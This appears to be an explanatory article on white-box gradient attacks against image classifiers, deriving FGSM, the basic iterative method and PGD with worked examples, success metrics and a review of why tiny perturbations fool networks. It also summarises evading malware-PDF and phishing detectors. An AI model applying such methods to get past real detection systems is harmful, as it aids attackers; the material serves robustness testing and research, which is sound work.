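# Gradient-based white-box attacks on image classifiers and the role of perturbation size

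## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "harbour" or "farmland". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. The change can be too small for a person comparing the two pictures to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they have not solved the problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe networks as still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

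Anyone who has a copy of the weights can use calculus to look for such changes. They compute how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, then adjust the pixel values in the direction that increases the error.

### From pixel values to a gradient

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture 32 pixels square holds 3,072 numbers and one 224 pixels square holds 150,528. The network turns this list, $x$, into one score per class; the technical name for these scores is logits. A function called softmax then converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities:

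$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_c$. Training also requires a single number that measures how wrong the output is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

An absurdly small case makes this concrete. Take a grey picture of three pixels with stored values 74, 102 and 153 out of 255. Dividing by 255 gives 0.29, 0.40 and 0.60. Suppose the classifier knows two classes and computes

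- harbour score: $20x_1 - 10x_2 + 10x_3$
- farmland score: $-10x_1 + 10x_2 + 10x_3$

The scores are 7.80 and 7.10, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. If the picture shows a harbour, the label is right and the loss is 0.40.

During training, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, treating the pixels as constants. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and applies the chain rule one step further back, to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes as $\nabla_x L(x,y)$.

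In the three-pixel case, one can compute the gradient by hand. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is $p_c - 1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for any other, which here gives −0.33 for harbour and +0.33 for farmland. Multiplying these by each pixel's weights for the two classes and adding the results gives about −9.9 for the first pixel, +6.6 for the second and 0 for the third. Darkening the first pixel or brightening the second therefore raises the loss, while changing the third has no effect on it.

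A deeper network only adds factors to the product. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, write out the case of one hidden layer and one output $g$. In slightly different letters, their formula is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)\,v_{ki}$$

where $a_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ is the weight from the unit to the final output. Everything on the right is either a weight or a number that the network has already computed on its way to a prediction. One backward pass delivers the derivatives for all the pixels together, which is why these attacks are cheap for anyone with the weights and unavailable in this form to anyone without them.

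### The attacker's problem

Write δ for the change to the picture, one number per pixel value. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range for an image.

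The attacker's goal is a wrong label. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) counts an attack as successful when the highest-scoring class for $x+\delta$ differs from $y$ and $\delta$ respects both constraints. Attacks use the loss as a stand-in for this goal because it changes smoothly, while correctness jumps between two values and gives no slope to follow. An attack can raise the loss a good deal and still fail because the correct class narrowly keeps the highest score.

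Without a perturbation budget the attack would be pointless, because the attacker could replace the harbour with a photograph of a field. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that the budget assumes a small enough change leaves the true class unchanged, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. They concede that such budgets are "highly limited" as models of real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

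The problem above is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a particular wrong class $t$ and minimises the loss for it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,t)$$

under the same constraints. With two classes the versions coincide. With a thousand, an untargeted attack can settle for whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so one would expect the targeted attack to need a larger change. It does, but not by much. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the two on three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and found that a chosen target cost only modest extra distortion and that the extra shrank as the pictures grew. (The vocabulary varies. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call these attacks "error-generic"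 and "error-specific", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.)

The double bars in $\|\delta\|$ stand for a norm, a way of boiling a whole list of changes down to one size. Two norms dominate the literature:

- L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squares.

Suppose the attacker darkens the first of the three pixels by 8, brightens the second by 6, and leaves the third unchanged. Then δ = (−8, +6, 0), its L∞ norm is 8, and its L2 norm is √(64 + 36) = 10. The scores change to 6.94 for harbour and 7.65 for farmland. The probability of "harbour" drops from 0.67 to 0.33, the loss rises from 0.40 to 1.11, and the predicted label changes from "harbour" to "farmland".

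Those sizes use the scale on which 8-bit image files store pixels, from 0 to 255. Most machine-learning software first divides pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. On that scale the same change has an L∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.031, and an L2 norm of about 0.039. A perturbation budget is therefore ambiguous unless its scale is known. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range.

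Converting an L∞ budget into an L2 budget requires knowing the size of the image. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full amount, while an L2 limit applies to the combined change across all values. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.7, while shifting all 150,528 values of a larger image by the same amount produces a change of about 12.2.

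### Where the attacks came from

The basic idea is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. Two groups independently developed gradient-based versions in 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025).

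Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that classify inputs as malicious or legitimate. Their attack moves a sample down the gradient of the detector's "malicious" score and, if the sample is then further from the original than a permitted distance, projects it back to the edge of the permitted region. They first tried it on handwritten digits, making a classifier mistake a "3" for a "7". They then ran a more practical test on malware hidden in PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

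Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that makes the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping pixels in range, rather than maximising the loss within a fixed budget. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target class, and searched over the weighting. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from the gradients at earlier steps. The resulting changes made AlexNet label pictures it had classified correctly as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

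This method was slow because each picture needed its own optimisation, with many gradient computations. Goodfellow and colleagues say this made training on such examples impractical. Their fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation per picture.

### What the attacker knows and controls

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input at test time and leaves the trained model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by adding altered or mislabelled pictures to the training set, so that the resulting model is faulty. Testing with evasion attacks therefore measures a weakness in a model whose training was not tampered with.

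Evasion attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. An attacker without them has two main options. One is a transfer attack, in which the attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples for it, and then presents them to the real target. This works because different models often fail on the same inputs, as Szegedy and colleagues had already observed across networks with different architectures and training data. In the PDF experiments, attackers using a substitute detector trained on just 100 files, labelled by querying the target, evaded detection only slightly less often than attackers with full knowledge.

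The attacker's other option is to query the target repeatedly. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change with the input. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes, which NIST says typically takes recent methods under 1,000 queries.

Transfer is much less reliable against a hardened model. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 transfer and query attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target used a defence from 2020.

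Real attackers seldom have the model's weights, and some do not use optimisation at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. White-box tests are still useful, mainly because extra knowledge never hurts an attacker, who can always ignore it. A model that truly withstands white-box attacks within some budget therefore also withstands transfer and query attacks within that budget, but Carlini and colleagues stress that the reverse does not follow. They also invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Experiments by Djilani and colleagues offer some support, since models built to resist strong white-box attacks also held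 up better against other attacks.

"Worst case" here describes the attacker's knowledge, and the attack may not find the worst δ. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that finding the true maximum is computationally intractable in most practical cases, so the damage an attack causes is only a lower bound on the damage possible. Mathematical certificates can provide an upper bound, but it is usually far above the lower one. A successful attack therefore proves that the classifier can be fooled on that picture, but an attack may fail just because the search was poor.

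### Two ways to count success

Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on 100 pictures at a fixed ε. It labels 90 correctly before the attack and 27 afterwards.

| | Correct after attack | Wrong after attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before attack | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Wrong before attack | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified pictures that the classifier gets wrong under attack, here 63 out of 90, or 70%. Robust accuracy is the share of all pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, here 27 out of 100. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues relate the two by the identity robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), which here gives 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The identity holds as long as the tester leaves the ten initially misclassified pictures unperturbed and counts them as wrong.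 If the tester perturbs those too, the classifier may label a few correctly by accident, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mentions.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. A weaker classifier that labels 60 images correctly before the attack and 27 after it has the same robust accuracy, but the attack success rate against it is only 55% because it labeled fewer images correctly before the attack.

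Some researchers use different definitions. Djilani and colleagues count every picture whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was right, and divide by the total number of pictures. For the table above, this would give between 63% and 73%, depending on how many of the ten initially misclassified pictures also changed label. Other researchers set no budget and report the median size of the change needed. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), this mismatch hampers comparisons between attacks.

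Robust accuracy also has a stricter meaning, the share of pictures for which no δ within the budget succeeds. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured figure can only overestimate this share, since a better attack may break pictures that survived. The two figures agree when the measured one is 0%, because the true share can't be lower. They report this result for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which correctly labels 94.78% of the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set but has a robust accuracy of 0% under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

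## The fast gradient sign method

Searching for the worst δ is intractable, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces the loss with a linear approximation and solves that easier problem exactly. The solution moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that value.

### Deriving the step

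Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$. For a small change δ, the first-order approximation of the loss is

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Under an L∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, and the sum splits into one small problem per pixel value. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε, and where it is zero the choice makes no difference. The attacked image is therefore

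$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Each pixel value adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the sum, so the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. A pixel value with a tiny derivative changes as much as one with a huge derivative, because changing it by $\varepsilon$ too does not increase the L∞ norm.

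An L2 budget leads to a different step. The sum is the dot product of $g$ and δ, and for a δ of fixed length the dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as $g$. This gives

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

with a predicted rise of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Researchers usually call this version the fast gradient method. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) derives it in the same way, for neural networks that decode transmitted signals. Most of the change now falls on the pixels with the largest derivatives.

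A third formula, $x + \varepsilon g$, uses the raw gradient. Wiyatno and colleagues list it as a separate attack, the fast gradient value method, but *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) calls it FGSM. In this formula, ε is only a multiplier, so the size of the change also depends on the magnitude of the gradient. If the classifier is very confident, the gradient is close to zero and the image hardly changes.

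For a targeted attack the attacker wants a low loss for the chosen class $t$, so the step goes down the gradient of that loss:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

Finally, the attacker clips the result to the valid range by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With the L∞ step, the clipped result is still the best solution to the approximate problem, because each pixel value moves as far in its chosen direction as the perturbation limit and the valid range allow. With the L2 step, clipping can leave part of the allowed perturbation unused, when the attacker could have used it to change other pixels more. Clipping is optional in the cleverhans library, so a tester who forgets to turn it on may count inputs with pixel values that an image file can't store.

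### A worked example

Take a classifier with four pixel values and a single score, $w\cdot x + b$, which predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Let

$$w = (2,\,-1,\,0.5,\,-1.5), \quad x = (0.6,\,0.4,\,0.5,\,0.3), \quad b = -0.2$$

The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.4. Suppose the positive class is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. At ε = 0.1:

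| Pixel | Weight | Before | After | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.15 |

The changes add up to −0.5 and the score becomes −0.1, so the label flips. For any ε, the score after the attack is $0.4 - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The L1 norm of $w$ is 5, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.4/5 = 0.08. The direction of the changes also matters, because of the 16 ways to move each of the four values up or down by 0.1, only this one brings the score below zero.

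Under an L2 budget, the threshold is 0.4 divided by the L2 norm of $w$ (about 2.74), or 0.146. The L∞ attack at its own threshold has an L2 length of 0.16, slightly more than the L2 attack needs. The L2 attack moves the first pixel by 0.107, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.08.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the change within the L∞ budget that raises the loss most, but its linear approximation can still misestimate the size of the increase. For the three-pixel harbour classifier described earlier, the derivatives were −9.9, +6.6 and 0. For an FGSM step of 8/255, the approximation gives an increase of 8/255 × 16.5, or about 0.52. The loss actually rises by 0.81, from 0.40 to 1.21, because softmax followed by cross-entropy is convex in the scores, even though the scores are linear in the pixels.

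### The experiments of 2014

The best-known FGSM example uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled the photograph correctly, but after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007 it labelled the image "gibbon" with high confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest possible difference between pixel values in an 8-bit image.

To test the attack on whole test sets, Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, but also tried CIFAR-10. Their main deep model was a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The confidence in the table is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

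| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
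| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without the attack, the same logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of digits, and the generative model only 0.88%. Averaging over twelve networks gave little protection. The ensemble's error rate was 87.9% even when the attack used the gradient of just one member.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range, or about 64 grey levels, and the changes are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the attacked digits. The CIFAR-10 ε isn't comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale, because preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

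### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Before FGSM, researchers suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were so nonlinear that wrong answers lay in countless tiny pockets around every image. Szegedy and colleagues had compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

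Their argument starts with a single linear score:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

If $\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, the second term equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$. The L∞ norm of $\delta$ is $\varepsilon$ for any $n$, but the change in the score grows with $n$. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is one grey level, 1/255, the score changes by 0.12 for 3,072 pixel values and by 5.9 for 150,528.

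Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its upward and downward contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical effect of random ±ε noise grows only with the square root of $n$. For the larger image, this effect is about 0.015 instead of 5.9. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under an aligned change that is no larger. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding random ±0.25 noise to the training digits barely helped a maxout network, whose error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%.

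Deep networks are not linear, but their designers use components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that networks built this way are close enough to linear to fail like linear models. They also plotted a maxout network's ten class scores for one digit as ε varied, and the scores followed long straight segments. The wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets of the input space.

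The linear view also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a change only has to point roughly along the gradient, and different networks learn similar weights from similar data, one change should fool many of them in the same way. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models. When a linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular stored points, the figure was 54.3%. RBF networks also lost confidence when attacked. The one in the table averaged 60.6% confidence on clean digits and 1.2% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

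### What later work did to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first disputed the dimensional argument. The attack's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, because it is a sum over the same pixels. If the two grow together, a larger image is no easier to attack. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers got 2.7% of clean digits wrong. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in each case.

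This objection depends on how the weights relate to the images. Enlarging a digit also enlarges the matching pattern in the classifier's weights, so the score grows as fast as the change the attack makes to it. If the weights were unrelated to the image, the score would grow only with the square root of $n$, and the 2014 argument would hold.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by building a linear classifier that had none. Their artificial images were 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black for one class and all white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To change its answer for an image with a black right half, an attacker has to turn that half grey and then white, and a person would then agree with the new label.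 They added that the change that fools a linear digit classifier is visible and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fooled GoogLeNet looks like faint noise.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" proposes that the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) tilts until it lies close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Adding a component to a linear classifier's weight vector $w$ along a direction in which the images hardly vary leaves their scores almost unchanged, so accuracy does not suffer. But it makes $w$ longer, which brings the images closer to the boundary, because an image's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of $w$. In one idealised calculation with two directions, the variance along one was a millionth of that along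 the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the label of only 0.2% of the points.

Overfitting can cause such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise and trained without regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting every training image), the weights tilted away from the direction joining the two class averages by 97% of a right angle. The resulting adversarial changes were barely perceptible and looked like noise, as with GoogLeNet. With suitable regularisation, the tilt was only about 3% of a right angle. They hypothesised that something similar happens in deep networks, but did not know how to regularise such networks effectively.

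Their criticism leaves open whether deep networks are nearly linear around an image. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any straight line through image space, its output follows one linear formula until a unit switches on or off, and then follows another. Their algorithm finds every switch exactly. A literal reading of the 2014 argument requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same linear piece, with no switches between them.

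They found many pieces, and more along the FGSM direction than along random directions. On one of their two datasets, normally trained networks had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance along the FGSM line as along random lines. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so roughly a quarter of the FGSM lines had no excess.

The number of linear pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes, since a network could pass through hundreds of pieces with nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This counts against the linear explanation, but the figure doesn't distinguish changes in the gradient's direction from changes in its length. A gradient that kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its original length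 would also differ by 250%, and FGSM would still be moving in the right direction.

More recent measurements of the decision boundary support the same conclusion. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary curved considerably more within these adversarial directions than within random ones, but it stayed close to the image. The distance rose slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it was usually not much greater between the chosen directions than along them. These results support the 2014 claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions, but count against the claim that the surroundings are flat.

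The linear explanation also fits poorly with findings on networks trained to resist attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that these networks have up to five times fewer linear pieces, and Paiton and colleagues found that their decision boundaries are flatter. If excessive linearity caused vulnerability to attack, one would expect resistant networks to be less linear.

The explanation has held up best in theory, for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step along the plain gradient is enough to change the answer of a two-layer network of this kind. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers by showing that they are very close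 to linear around a given input.

The newest result covers convolutional networks, the kind most used for images. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that with a probability of at least 95% a single gradient step changes the answer of a random one. The step is tiny. For an input with $d$ values, most of them not close to zero, its length is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. Their proof sketch rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

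- The network's output at $x$ is at most some constant $a$ in absolute value.
- The gradient at $x$ has a length of at least some constant $C$.
- Anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient differs from the one at $x$ by at most $C/3$.

The slope therefore stays above $2C/3$ throughout a path that follows the gradient. Moving a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the output must change sign. The third fact, that the gradient stays nearly constant over the distance the attack needs, is a precise form of the linear explanation. The proof requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers that do not widen much.

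Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves this near-linearity, and measurements on trained networks suggest that it often does not. The 2014 argument that many small aligned changes add up to a large one, in a way that random changes do not, still holds, as does the idea of broad adversarial regions. The claim that excessive linearity is the main cause has held up less well, but no other cause is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, blame superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. In toy models, they showed that changing superposition changes robustness and vice versa, but in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they showed only that changing robustness changes superposition.

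Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation based on high dimension. They estimate that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of that class occupy around 20. A set that spans so many dimensions passes close to every image. They also point out that the linear explanation does not easily explain why attacks that take repeated steps do better than FGSM in practice. If the gradient's signs never changed within the perturbation budget, such an attack would end up exactly where FGSM does.

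### One gradient for the whole distance

FGSM requires about as little computation as a gradient attack can. It takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass, which is why it is called "fast," according to *TabAttackBench* (2025). Checking whether the label changed takes one more forward pass.

FGSM is fast because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, but it then relies on that gradient for the full distance ε. The predicted increase in loss is proportional to ε, while the leading error in that prediction grows with ε² where the loss is smoothly curved, so the prediction becomes less reliable as ε increases.

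A small invented case shows how a larger step can do worse than a smaller one. Suppose only one pixel matters, its value is 0.5, and the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class) is

$$0.1 - 5(x-0.5) + 15\max(0,\;x-0.54)$$

The last term is a ReLU unit that becomes active when the pixel value exceeds 0.54. At 0.5 the margin is 0.1 and its slope is −5, so FGSM brightens the pixel. With ε = 0.03 the pixel reaches 0.53, the margin falls to −0.05 and the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.1 the pixel reaches 0.6, where the linear approximation gives a margin of −0.4 but the true margin is +0.5. The attack has therefore increased the margin of the correct class, even though every pixel value between 0.52 and 0.55 is within the budget and would have caused a misclassification. Papernot and colleagues say that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely, which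 is a fair rule of thumb but does not always hold.

An attack that recomputed the gradient every 0.01, as the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent do in many dimensions, would turn back soon after passing 0.54. FGSM's changes can be much larger than necessary. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary lies and moves there, made changes about a fifth the size of FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about a tenth on ImageNet. Part of that gap arises because FGSM uses a single gradient, and part because it always makes the largest change allowed, even when a much smaller one would have changed the classification.

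## Repeated steps: the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

An attacker can take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each, instead of relying on one gradient for the whole perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a small FGSM step and clips any pixel value that gets too far from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the usual white-box test, is nearly the same but normally starts from a random point near the image.

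### The basic iterative method

The changes that satisfy an L∞ budget form a box around the original image, with a side of length 2ε for each pixel value. (The literature calls any such set a ball, whatever its shape.) BIM climbs the loss inside this box:

1. Start at the original image, $x_0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, $x_t$.
3. Raise every pixel value that has a positive derivative by the step size α, and lower every one that has a negative derivative by α.
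4. Clip each pixel value to within ε of its value in the original image, and to the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In one line,

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

Each round takes about as much computation as one run of FGSM. The clipping box is always centred on the original image $x$. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) centres it on $x_t$ instead, presumably by mistake. A box centred there would never restrict a step shorter than ε, so the total change could grow with every round.

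Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0-to-255 scale and set α to 1, so each step moved a pixel value by one grey level. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this heuristic to let the image reach the edge of the box without making experiments on ImageNet too computationally demanding. At ε = 16, a pixel value can move only two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge.

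### A curved example

Suppose an attacker changes two pixel values by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the loss rises by

$$\Delta L = \delta_1 + \delta_2 - 8\delta_2^2$$

The label flips once this gain exceeds 0.1. Both pixel values are far enough from 0 and 1 that the valid range never limits the perturbation. The derivative with respect to $\delta_1$ is always 1. The derivative with respect to $\delta_2$ is $1 - 16\delta_2$, which is positive at first and turns negative when $\delta_2$ passes 0.0625.

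At the original image both derivatives are 1, so FGSM raises both pixel values by ε:

- At ε = 0.1 the gain is 0.1 + 0.1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the label flips.
- At ε = 0.2 the gain is 0.2 + 0.2 − 8 × 0.04 = 0.08, and the attack fails.

BIM with α = 0.05 and the larger budget of 0.2 goes as follows.

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Gain | Derivative for δ₂ | Next move of δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | up |
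| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.2 | up |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.6 | down |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.18 | +0.2 | up |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.6 | down |
| 5 | 0.20 (clipped from 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.23 | +0.2 | up |
| 6 | 0.20 (clipped from 0.25) | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.6 | down |

The label flips at step 2, and the gain keeps growing until step 5. After that, $\delta_1$ stays on the face of the box while $\delta_2$ alternates between 0.05 and 0.10 for as long as the attack runs. The largest possible gain is 0.23125, at (0.2, 0.0625), a point that steps of 0.05 can't reach. Reducing α to 0.0125 at step 5 would reach it in one more step.

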